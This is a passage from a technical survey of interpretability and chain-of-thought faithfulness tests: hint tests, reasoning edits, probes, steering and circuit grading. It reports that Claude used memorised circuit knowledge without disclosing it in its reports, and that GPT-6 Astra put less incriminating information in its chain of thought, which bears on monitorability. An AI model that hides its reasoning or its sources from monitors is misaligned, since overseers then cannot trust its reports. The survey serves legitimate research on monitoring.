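where $\tau$ translates the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables and $\omega$ finds the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

The reference is still the model's own output, but from an altered run. An interpretation that only repeated the original answer would predict "yes" and fail. The test also checks an intermediate step, which the ordinary faithfulness score does not.

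Swapping $B_1$ requires knowing which activations hold it. Networks usually spread such information over many neurons, so researchers train a map that re-expresses the activations in a form where $B_1$ is separate from other information. They train the map to make the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's predictions, and they later score that same match.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Each layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, and changing its activations must be able to produce any output. The network must also have room for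 the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the map can then do the algorithm's computation itself, by recovering the input from the activations, working out what the algorithm would answer, and supplying activations that produce that answer.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. Using flexible maps, they got 100% interchange intervention accuracy for a simple John-and-Mary algorithm on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, accuracy came close to 100% only in a fully trained model. Even with flexible maps, accuracy stayed at about 50% for one algorithm for the matching task, which they attribute to their maps being too small, and it was low on the John-and-Mary task when the test used names not seen in training.

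The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar objection decades ago. They argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, ordinary objects implement all sorts of programs. Geiger and colleagues accept the new theorem, and even that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that an explanation should usually also predict what the system will do on inputs beyond those used to find the mapping. A network that has really learned to compare matches should also be able to compare pairs of arrows once it can tell up from down. By this standard, the maps that failed on new names explain very little.

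Many researchers allow only linear maps, which makes the test harder to pass but assumes that networks store information linearly, and Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that don't. A strict map also doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues' 159 placements all passed the interchange test perfectly without a learned map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable is.

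### Grading against published circuits

Another option is to replace the model's output with a different reference, such as circuits that human experts have already explained. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested this on a system built around Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The system received the components of a known circuit, designed and ran experiments on each, and described what each one did. Claude then grouped components with similar roles. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged which of the experts' descriptions each of the system's descriptions matched.

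When the experimenters asked Claude about the John-and-Mary circuit without giving it any data, it listed the attention heads and their published roles from memory. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original terminology, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit. On other tasks, it could often guess roles close to the published ones.

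To test whether the system used its experimental results at all, the researchers mixed them with scrambled versions. Performance changed little at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once the scrambled part exceeded 70%. Memory therefore can't explain all of the system's success, though it may explain some.

The experts' descriptions were also imperfect. One published analysis described a head in Pythia-160m as attending to the previous word. In 150 ordinary texts, that word received the most attention only 42% of the time. A system that described the head's behavior accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

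The paper therefore proposes a score that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The experimenters separately swapped the weights that determine where each head attends and the weights that determine what it passes on, then averaged the resulting changes in the model's next-word probabilities. A grouping scores well if heads are more interchangeable with members of their own group than with those of the nearest other group. On the five tasks tested, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, so it is possible for a wrong grouping to score badly.

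This score also uses the model's own output as the reference, and it has several weaknesses as a test of explanations. The most serious is that it doesn't depend on the descriptions of the heads, so a good score is no evidence that those descriptions are correct. If the system grouped the right heads but swapped the descriptions of those that copy names and those that suppress them, its score would be the same.

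Two heads may also seem interchangeable because neither has much effect on the chosen prompts, or because other heads compensate for the swap. A system allowed to measure these swaps could sort heads by the results and score very well without learning what any of them does. The paper suggests using the score to choose the best of several runs, but this selection would inflate the winning score, and the chosen grouping would need a separate test.

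On four of the five tasks, groupings closer to the experts' tended to score higher, which is the main evidence that the score works. The correlation was strongest (0.74) for the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2, the one Claude had memorized. A system that remembered the published groups would do well on both measures, so we can't use the new score to tell whether a grouping came from experiments or from memory.

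## Do tests of a chain of thought measure faithfulness or only consistency?

A chain of thought is a claim about how the model reached its answer, but unlike a probe reading or a circuit, it may also be one of the steps that led there. Researchers can edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes, or edit the question and see whether the chain of thought mentions the edit. Both tests use the model's own output as the reference, which is why researchers disagree about what passing them shows.

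### Editing the reasoning

The best-known edits come from Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, describe four of them:

| Edit to the text | What the model does next | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Answers at once (forced answering) | The answer changes |
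| Insert a mistake | Rewrites the rest, then answers | The answer changes |
| Reword the beginning | Rewrites the rest, then answers | The answer stays the same |
| Replace it with dots | Answers | The answer changes |

In one example, a model works out 3! (1 × 2 × 3) in its chain of thought and answers 6. When experimenters change the written product to 8, the model still answers 6, so it evidently didn't take its answer from that line.

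A line of reasoning may still be accurate even if the model ignores an edit to it. The model may have multiplied the numbers both in its activations and in the text, and so not needed the text to reach its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank raise a related problem, which is that Lanham and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning improved accuracy only slightly, so a model that ignores an edit may be working from the question instead.

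If altering the chain of thought changes the answer, the model used the text, but the text may still mislead a reader. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) distinguish causal faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the text, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect how the model decided. They point out that a model could come to use words differently from people, or hide information in them, so that its answer would depend on a text that people misread.

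A model can score very high or very low on some of these tests just because its answers rarely change. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests on 11 open language models. GPT-2, a much weaker model than the others, was right 37% of the time when judging how two sentences relate, where guessing gives 33%. Its answers hardly ever changed after an edit, so it scored 0% on the three tests that require a change and 100% on rewording, which requires the answer to stay the same. None of these four scores shows whether its explanations were accurate.

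### Planting a hint

The other common test changes the question rather than the chain of thought. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added features that push a model towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned them. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the same idea to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

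In the Australian example, the friend's remark is the hint. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" without the remark, and researchers then add it. There are four possible outcomes, shown here with the kind of text the model might write:

| | Text mentions the remark | Text doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes to Sydney | "The friend says Sydney, so it is probably Sydney" | "Sydney is the largest city, so it is the capital" |
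| Answer stays Canberra | "The friend says Sydney, but it is Canberra" | "Parliament sits in Canberra" |

If the answer changes and the text doesn't mention the remark, the text has left out something that made the difference, provided the change wasn't a coincidence. This is the most informative outcome, but coincidences can happen because models often choose their words partly at random. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" 10% of the time without the remark and 40% of the time with it. If the remark never turns a "Sydney" answer into a different one, about a quarter of the "Sydney" answers given with the remark would have occurred anyway, and a text that omits the remark in those cases has omitted nothing relevant. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filtering method to make such tests less sensitive to this noise.

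If the answer changes and the text credits the remark, the text correctly reports that the answer depended on it. How informative this is depends on how often the text also credits the remark when the answer doesn't change. Suppose researchers test two models 100 times each. In both, the answer changes 40 times and the text credits the remark in 10 of those cases, so both score 25%. In the 60 cases where the answer stays the same, the first model credits the remark 3 times and the second 15 times. The first model is therefore five times as likely to credit the remark when it changed the answer (25% against 5%). The second is equally likely to credit it either way, so its text doesn't help a reader tell whether the remark changed the answer.

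When the text mentions the remark but the answer doesn't change, the text can still be accurate, since it may consider the remark and reject it. If the text doesn't mention the remark and the answer doesn't change, we learn almost nothing from that case by itself, because a model that never reported any influence would produce the same result. Parcalabescu and Frank count these cases as faithful, which is why GPT-2 scored 100% on the hint test for the sentence task. Other studies leave them out.

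Siegel and colleagues found the same weakness in a related test that inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions it. A model that copied out the whole question as its explanation would get a perfect score. They therefore measure how far each word shifts the model's probabilities, using

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

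where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the insertion. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. In one case, Llama 2 70B read that four horses were pulling a carriage and judged whether the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" cut the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, a shift of about 0.70. The new explanation was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny, which counts as a mention.

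The correction reversed a comparison between tasks. When Llama 2 70B wrote its explanation before answering, it left out 28.8% of the answer-changing words on commonsense questions and 37.2% on sentence pairs, so its commonsense explanations looked more faithful. But the correlation between a word's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation was only 0.038 for commonsense questions, against 0.304 for sentence pairs. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the commonsense explanations repeated so much of the question that they mentioned influential and irrelevant words alike. Their score can detect this copying, but it doesn't account for what the explanation says about the word.

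OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* handles the problem by multiplying the true positive rate by the true negative rate. When this measure is applied to mentions of a hint, a model that copies everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. But the product needs a baseline too, because a model that mentioned the hint at random half the time would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That is slightly more than the 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24 of the first model above, whose mentions were informative.

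### Reversed questions and removed words

Some tests need neither a hint nor an edit to the text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) compared a model's answers to a question and its reverse. For example, researchers might ask in separate conversations whether Canberra is further south than Sydney and whether Sydney is further south than Canberra. If the model answers "yes" both times, with a plausible argument each time, at least one argument supports a false conclusion.

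A single contradiction could come from a factual error, such as a wrong latitude in one conversation, that the chain of thought reports faithfully. A pattern of contradictions is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. If a model answers "yes" to both versions of many questions, something is pushing it towards "yes" that its written reasoning about latitudes doesn't mention. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model that recalled the right answer both times and invented an argument for it would also pass every time.

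Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had models redo a task without the words the models had called important. For example, a model might judge a film review negative and mark "hollow" as the decisive word. The experimenters then remove that word and give the model the edited review in a new conversation. If the model still judges the review negative, it evidently didn't need "hollow" to reach that judgment.

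This is the comprehensiveness test for attributions, except that the model chooses the words. It has the same problems with redundant words and damaged inputs, and a model could score well by marking every word. Parcalabescu and Frank describe a counterpart to the sufficiency test, in which experimenters build a new question from the reasons in the explanation and check whether the answer stays the same.

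### Is consistency all these tests can show?

Parcalabescu and Frank object that none of these tests examines the model's internal processes. The tests give the model designed inputs and check whether its outputs are consistent with each other. But a model's answers and explanations could agree even if separate parameters produced them, and a model that used the same parameters for both could still contradict itself. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and that researchers should stop calling these faithfulness tests.

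Siegel and colleagues reply that intervening on the input reveals something about the model's reasoning. If adding a word changes the output, the reasoning depends on that word in that context, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. Siegel and colleagues add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a better test. One well-known method for reading a model's knowledge from its activations turned out to pick up features unrelated to knowledge.

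Each side is right about a different claim. If the chain of thought attributes the answer "Sydney" to the friend's remark, the model's outputs are enough to confirm that the answer depended on the remark. They would also have counted against a chain of thought that credited only the size of the city. But neither a hint test nor a deletion test can show how the model used the remark. If the chain of thought also describes how, it is circular to treat a pass as evidence for that description.

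The argument about separate parts of the model applies best to explanations written after the answer. In a chain of thought, the answer comes last and can depend on the text, so an experimenter who edits the text may be changing a step in the process that produces the answer. Editing tests therefore do more than compare outputs, but only on questions where the model relies on what it wrote.

A faithful chain of thought can probably also fail these tests. The multiplication example fails the inserted-mistake test even if the model did multiply, so a failure needs to be interpreted as carefully as a pass.

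### Comparing what the answer and the explanation draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation. They first calculate a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each input token $j$, then turn it into a share of the total:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

For the explanation, they do this for every token the model wrote and average the results. If $a_j$ is the share of token $j$ in producing the answer and $e_j$ its average share in producing the explanation, then

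$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the two sets of shares are proportional, and it can fall as low as −1 because tokens can count against an output. Suppose we divide the Australian prompt into the question, the friend's remark and everything else. If their shares are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in the answer and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the explanation, CC-SHAP is about 0.54. This low score would indicate that the answer drew mainly on the remark while the explanation drew mainly on the question.

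CC-SHAP gives a graded score and doesn't require anyone to judge whether a text mentions a hint. Parcalabescu and Frank think it comes closer to the model's workings than the other tests, but they acknowledge that it too measures consistency. The objection still applies to CC-SHAP because its Shapley values are computed from the model's outputs for partly hidden inputs.

A wrong explanation can also score well. Suppose the model writes, "The friend's remark is irrelevant, and Sydney is the capital because it is the largest city". Both this sentence and the answer depend heavily on the remark, so the shares may match closely even though the sentence denies the remark's influence.

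Parcalabescu and Frank consider it an advantage that CC-SHAP barely changes between runs. The model writes a different explanation each time, but the input shares stay almost the same. The explanations may differ only in wording, but if they differ in content, a score that stays the same can't be measuring whether that content is true. The results for GPT-2 are another reason for caution. When asked which of two sentences violates common sense, it was right 49% of the time, about as good as guessing, yet its chains of thought had the highest CC-SHAP score of all 11 models (0.35).

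Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared what happens inside a model when it answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. They ran five models both ways on each question and used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active just before each answer. The two lists overlapped a good deal. To test whether the shared features affected the answer, they removed them from the direct run and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

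Overlap predicted this effect poorly. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with about 50% if the two were unrelated. So even a comparison of internal features can show consistency without showing what causes the answer.

The removal test measures what drives the answer, and removing random other features had almost no effect. But it has a weakness as a test of the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues kept only questions where both runs gave the same answer, and they read the features just before the model gave it. Features that encode the coming answer would be active in both runs, and removing them would make that answer less likely, even if the chain of thought were made up. The comparison with random features can't rule this out.

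### Does leaving out the hint make a text unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers have concluded too much from the hint test. A transformer's computation is spread over many components, and any account of it in a few sentences must leave things out, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

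They first reproduced the usual result on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of hint: an opinion from a Stanford professor, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought in every setting did not mention it, and almost none mentioned the metadata or the squares.

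They then ran two other tests on the silent texts. The first replaced the text with dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. The second, from Tutek and colleagues' *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), trains the model to forget the content of one reasoning step and checks whether its direct answer changes. A text passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes that answer. For one of the models, at least half the texts this test could be applied to passed it in every setting.

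These results show that many of the silent texts were connected to the answer, but not that the hint test misjudged them, because the tests measure different things. The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without the text, while the dots test counts a text as faithful only when removing it changes the answer. A text will therefore rarely pass both, so some of the disagreement between these two tests comes from how they are defined.

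Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the estimate reached almost 0.9 for one small model at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. They take the rise as a sign that many of the omissions are due to limited room in the chain of thought rather than unfaithfulness.

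The rise is weak evidence for that. More samples don't give any single text more room, and the chance of at least one mention goes up with $k$ whatever the cause. If each text independently mentions the hint with probability 0.13, then

$$1-(1-0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

although 87% of texts omit it. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the curves for metadata and black squares stayed almost flat, which they would not expect if mentions were random. But a very low mention rate also produces an almost flat curve. At 0.5% per text, the chance after 16 samples is only about 8%.

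Their most useful experiment separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. Let $p(q, t)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $q$ and text $t$. The plain question is $x$, the question with the hint is $x_h$, and the model wrote $c$ and $c_h$ in response to them. Averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

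Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.10 when it sees the plain question and the text it originally wrote for it. Adding the friend's remark but keeping that text raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving out the remark but supplying the text the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the texts didn't mention the professor. So the texts helped determine the answers, rather than being added after the hint had already settled them.

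An indirect effect doesn't mean the text reveals the remark's influence, though. If the remark leads the model to write a one-sided case for Sydney, that case will push the answer towards Sydney even after the remark is removed. The text would then be a real step in the process but leave out why the model took it. Whether the text is unfaithful depends on what a reader takes it to show. It is accurate as a record of the argument that preceded the answer, but wrong as an account of why the model argued for Sydney.

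The automated judge that looked for mentions of the hint was also inaccurate. It found only 31% of the mentions in a hand-checked sample, and only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

### Training for one test and scoring on another

If these tests measured a single property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled several chains of thought per question, scored them on one test, and trained the model towards the highest-scoring ones.

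Training a model for one of the four editing tests improved its score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. About 36 of each 72 would be expected by chance. The tests therefore have something in common, but a gain on one does not reliably predict a gain on another. Training for the inserted-mistake test worsened the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a model scores well on the rewording test by keeping its answer, but on the other three by changing it.

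Merging a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for truncation with one trained for dots made the conflict clearer. The truncation score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the dots score from 0.15 to 0.38. The rewording score, which should be 0, moved from −0.022 to −0.040. The merged model apparently depended more on its chain of thought in general, which would raise any score that rewards a changed answer, even if the model had not become more accurate about its own reasoning.

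Training for the unlearning test carried over more reliably, improving scores on the editing tests and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues consider it the better training target, but they don't claim that any of the tests is valid. They examined the texts and found that most of the gains from training on the editing tests came from reasoning that agreed better with the final answer. That supports Parcalabescu and Frank's description of these tests as measures of consistency.

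### Models that need less written reasoning

Mention rates from 2023 to 2025 describe models that laboratories have since replaced, and it isn't obvious whether the rates have risen or fallen. Zaman and Srivastava cite earlier work by Chua and Evans (2025) in which models trained to reason at length mentioned hints more often than ordinary ones. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI measures monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the text, so this result isn't directly comparable with a hint test.

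OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that are relevant to the editing tests. The institute estimated the length of competition maths problem that each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though the institute warns that Astra's result may be inflated if the model saw some of the problems in training.

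A model that can solve such problems without writing out its reasoning will often give the same answer after researchers truncate its text or replace it with dots. The tests will then count the text as unfaithful even if it is accurate. To test whether such a model uses its text, researchers first have to find questions it can't answer without writing, and these will be harder than the multiple-choice questions in most of the studies above.

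The institute also found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, although this control weakened over longer stretches of reasoning. In a hint test, a model may therefore mention or omit a hint because its instructions or training encouraged it to. A developer could raise a model's score by training it to mention every hint, without making the rest of its reasoning more faithful. Only a test with hints that don't affect the answer would expose this habit.

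## If the answer can be read off early, is the written reasoning for show?

A model that can answer a question immediately may still write several hundred words first. To find out whether those words contribute to the answer, researchers have looked for the answer in the model's activations while it is still writing.

They record a model's activations as it reasons and train a probe on them to predict which answer the model will eventually give, right or wrong. The correctness probes discussed earlier instead predict whether an answer is right. They then apply the new probe to the early parts of new chains of thought and compare its predictions with those of a reader who sees only the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer much earlier than the reader can, they call the reasoning in between performative, meaning that the text reads like deliberation although the model has already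 settled on an answer.

A probe that is supposed to predict the model's answer should be scored against that answer. But predicting the answer early doesn't show that the answer is already fixed.

### A probe, a forced answer and a reader

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this design to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

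They predicted the model's final answer in three ways at successive points in the text. The first was an attention probe, which combines the activations of all the tokens so far and learns how heavily to weight each one. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, it was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the text, while a linear probe reading one token at a time was right 32% of the time. The second was forced answering, which cuts the text short and makes the model choose an option immediately. The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the question and the partial text. They told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option.

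On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose through the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227. They concluded that reasoning is often performative on easy questions and more often genuine on hard ones.

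These figures are differences in slope, so 0.417 doesn't mean the probe was 42 points more accurate than the monitor. A useless probe that stayed at 25% while the monitor improved would also produce a large difference, though the accuracy curves rule that out here.

### Predicting a model by knowing the subject

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. Someone who knows the right answers but nothing about the model can predict 90% of its answers before it writes anything, without learning when the model decides on them.

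The same shortcut can make easy and hard questions look different. Suppose the model is right with probability $a$ and a predictor who simply tries to solve the question is right with probability $r$. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they choose the same option with probability

$$ar + \frac{(1-a)(1-r)}{3}$$

They agree 81% of the time on easy questions, where $a = r = 0.9$, and 28% of the time on hard questions, where $a = 0.7$ and $r = 0.3$. The predictor would therefore seem to show that the model decides early on easy questions and late on hard ones.

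The probe could take this shortcut if the activations contained information about which option was correct, but the monitor's instructions forbade it to solve the question. Some of the gap between them may therefore come from those instructions. A fairer comparison would add a baseline without access to the model's internals, such as a second reader who is allowed to solve the question.

Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels, and it was right only 28% of the time. But random labels are unrelated to both the correct answers and the model's answers, so this control can't show which of the two the original probe was using.

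Forced answering is better evidence because the target model itself produces the early answer. DeepSeek-R1 could evidently have answered most of the MMLU questions without its chain of thought, but it might still have changed its answers if the reasoning had gone differently.

### Available or decided?

One way to test whether a probe does more than find the right answer is to score it only on questions the model gets wrong. A predictor that always picks the right answer scores zero on these, so a probe that still predicts which wrong option the model will choose has found something else. That may only be a common mistake, since different models often choose the same wrong option, so another model's answers would make a good baseline. The sample would also be small, with only about 53 questions left if DeepSeek-R1 were right on 90% of the 528 MMLU test questions.

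Another control is to sample several chains of thought for each question and keep only the questions where the chains end in different answers. A probe can't predict these differences from the subject of the question, because the question is the same each time. If it can still predict each chain's final answer from the early part of the chain, it is using information specific to that chain, although a reader might be able to find the same information in the text.

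The most direct control is to change the reasoning and check whether the model still gives its early answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) did this with versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on addition problems. On ten problems, one version gave the right sum when asked directly but reached a wrong sum in its written reasoning. When Dalton fed that reasoning back to it, stopping just before the final answer, it gave the same wrong sum all ten times. A later version, which could also answer all ten directly, gave the wrong sum seven times. In these cases, the model followed the written reasoning even though the right answer was available before the reasoning began.

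Dalton also forced the model to answer at many points in its written reasoning. Accuracy was often high at the start, fell after the first few steps and recovered near the end. Dalton counted a model as committed at a given point only if its forced answers were right there and at every later point. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of cases met this standard, whichever version of the model wrote the reasoning and whichever continued it. But the interruption may cause part of the drop in accuracy. A model that has to answer in the middle of a column sum may report the partial result, even if its activations still contain enough information for the full answer.

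The right answer can be available even while a model reasons toward a wrong one. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from a chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer directly. On one arithmetic problem, the model answered 80 with a chain of thought and −40 without one, but an intervention built from the copied activations produced the right answer, 48.

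Their headline result is less informative because their method uses the right answers. For each question, they sorted the activations by whether copying them produced the right answer, and built a direction from the two groups. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B along that direction raised its accuracy from 46% to 85% across 25 tasks. Averaging the directions over a whole task removed the gain, so the result doesn't show a general method for getting right answers out of the model.

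### Forced answers as labels

Researchers also use forced answers to label the text. They find the first point at which the model can give the answer and mark everything after it as unnecessary. The labels depend heavily on which answer they look for.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the model's own final answer, right or wrong. They dropped questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the kind behind the large gap on MMLU. They also dropped cases where the full text raised the model's confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. This second rule favours questions the model ends up getting right, so the sample is poorly suited to testing wrong answers.

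In the remaining texts, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. On average, it came 13–23% of the way through the text for a version of Gemma 4, depending on the task, and 43–68% for GPT-OSS 20B. When they changed half the numbers before the boundary in GPT-OSS's solutions to competition maths problems, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs, compared with 72% when they changed half the numbers after it.

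Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no influence, but their comparison supports a weaker claim. When they changed the earlier numbers, they also removed the rest of the text, where the model might have noticed the errors. When they altered only the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the model still used that text. The original version of the later text may have left the answer unchanged because the two agreed.

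Scalena and colleagues also acknowledge that a prompt demanding an answer may push the model to commit when it would have kept deliberating. They trained probes to predict labels made from these forced answers, and note that the probes can inherit any bias in the labels. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) tests how much similar estimates depend on the random seed, the stop prompt and the model that extracts the answer, and reports high agreement across seeds. This agreement makes the estimates more reliable, but it doesn't remove bias caused by forcing an answer, so the model may not have settled on the answer it gave.

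Looking for the correct answer instead of the model's own creates a different problem, because a model that settles early on a wrong answer never counts as committed. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of measure. At each step, it compares the probability of the correct answer, read from the activations, with whether that answer has appeared in the text yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine models and seven sets of questions.

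Li and colleagues classify 58% of the disagreements as confabulated steps, where the reading disagreed with the text but barely changed during the step. As evidence that these steps did nothing, they report that 90.1% of them changed the probability by less than 0.001, but this nearly restates the definition. Their other check is much better. They replaced the text of such steps, and the accuracy of the final answers stayed essentially the same.

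### What steering adds

Some researchers also edit the activations to find out whether a model uses what a probe reads. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. The probe read the activations at the last token before the reasoning began.

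On anachronisms, the probe's AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of these questions right, so a probe that tracked only the right answers would have had an AUC of no more than about 0.84 for that model, however its errors were distributed. (This assumes that few of the errors were answers the experimenters couldn't parse.) The probe had therefore picked up the model's own tendencies, including its mistakes. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped accuracy most, the AUCs were lower, from 0.69 to 0.88.

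Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to their activations at every token they generated. For comparison, they added random directions of the same size at right angles to the probe's. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random ones for every model and task. The random directions still changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if a badly disrupted model starts guessing.

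Some of the steered texts contained invented facts that fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave correct premises and then drew the opposite conclusion, which Cox and colleagues take as evidence that the answer didn't depend on the written reasoning. But they acknowledge that they may have changed the answer directly, because they steered the answer tokens as well as the reasoning. A language model classified 108 of 200 sampled texts with changed answers as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, so steering often made the reasoning incoherent.

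The steering also began only after the token the probe had read. The experiment shows that the direction can affect the answer, but it never altered the state in which the answer was supposedly already fixed.

Another of their experiments suggests that "commitment" is too strong a word. On questions about anachronisms, replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 14% of answers, but replacing it with a subtly wrong argument changed 52–78%. The models apparently had a default answer before they began to write, but a wrong argument could change it.

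In other models, answers that could be read off early were harder to change by steering. For GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probe's AUC on anachronisms was above 0.9, but steering hardly changed the model's answers. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from early activations whether a model would call an external tool, and steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark.

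### What minimal pairs add

Steering tests whether a direction can affect the answer. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) also asks whether a probe has found a value the model computed or only traces of the question. The method uses minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token, so any later difference in the activations must come from that token.

Shalev Merin varied one digit in arithmetic word problems and looked for it in the activations at the end of the prompt. Comparing versions of the same question identified the digit with an average accuracy of 79–88% in three of the four models, and higher in the fourth. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was 12–27% accurate. An irrelevant number and a colour word were also detectable. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is absent. When a probe does predict a computed value, it may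 be detecting the inputs to the computation instead of the result.

Shalev Merin uses three tests to rule this out for a sum $a+b$. The first checks whether the sum is easier to read than it would be if the activations held only copies of $a$ and $b$. The second changes the problem from addition to subtraction. If the activations only mix the two numbers in some general way, $a+b$ and $a-b$ may be equally readable in both versions. The third is an interchange intervention, which swaps in the part of another prompt's activations that seems to hold the value.

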